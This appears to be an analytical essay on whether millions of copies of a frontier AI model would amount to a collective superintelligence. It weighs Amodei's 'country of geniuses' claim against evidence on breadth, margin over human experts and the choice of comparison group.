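In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known description of what copying an AI might achieve. He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

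If this described a real system, it would probably be a collective superintelligence, because it is hard to think of an institution that could keep up with it. Only about a thousand people have ever won a Nobel Prize, so millions of minds at that level would outnumber them several thousand to one, and they would also work faster.

In late 2026, the claim is most plausible about the number of copies and their speed, and least plausible about the quality of each copy. Today's best models can be called geniuses in mathematics, where proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a major achievement even for a laureate. But the experiments they planned for Epoch fell below the standard a laureate would need to meet to keep running a laboratory.

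The word "country" also overstates the variety among millions of copies of one model. Scientists in a real country went to different schools and have different rivalries, so somebody usually doubts what the others take for granted. Developers can give copies different instructions and reading material, or mix models from several companies, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that this replaces only part of the missing variety.

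Amodei expects that such a country would have to wait for experiments on cells and animals, for missing data and for human institutions. He guesses that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speedup from millions of minds that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so he already assumes that bottlenecks would keep most of the extra thinking from speeding up progress.

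### Intellect, breadth, margin and comparison group

A single model is a good candidate for an intellect. It can hold a real-time conversation on almost any subject, combine what it knows, and often notice when two of its statements conflict. Its long-term memory is poor, but people with severe amnesia have intellects too.

A team of copies of one model is a better candidate for superintelligence than Boeing, whose spokesperson knows little of what her colleagues know. The copies all start with the same knowledge, so any one of them can speak for the others about it. After that, each copy learns different things and has to report them. A team of thousands soon produces more than one copy can read, so the team becomes more like a company the longer a project lasts.

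Models most clearly fail the breadth condition. Unlike any earlier machine, they have knowledge in practically every field, but the condition requires them to outperform the best people in practically every field. In 2026 they did so in parts of mathematics and in persuasion by text. They matched the best people in forecasting and fell short in Epoch's everyday research work. Nobody has a comparable test for running a company or comforting a child. A team doesn't help much here, since copies share the original's weaknesses, though a mixed team could assign software work to Fable and mathematics to Astra.

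The margin varies just as widely. On the unit distance problem, AI produced a proof after people had failed for 80 years, but other problems remain unsolved. For persuasion, we can apply the rule from *AI 2027*, which requires an AI to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the typical professional. The best individual persuader shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points and an average canvasser by 6.9, so an AI would need 15.9. It managed 13.9 and falls short. If the typical professional is instead an elite debater, at 8.3, the AI needs only 13.1 and passes.

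The answer depends mainly on the comparison group. The best models would probably beat an average adult at most reading and writing tasks, but their record against competent professionals is mixed. Against groups, they have drawn with ten expert forecasters and helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do for 167 years. A superintelligence would need a lead like that in practically every field, and no model has yet planned a research project well enough to meet Epoch's standard.
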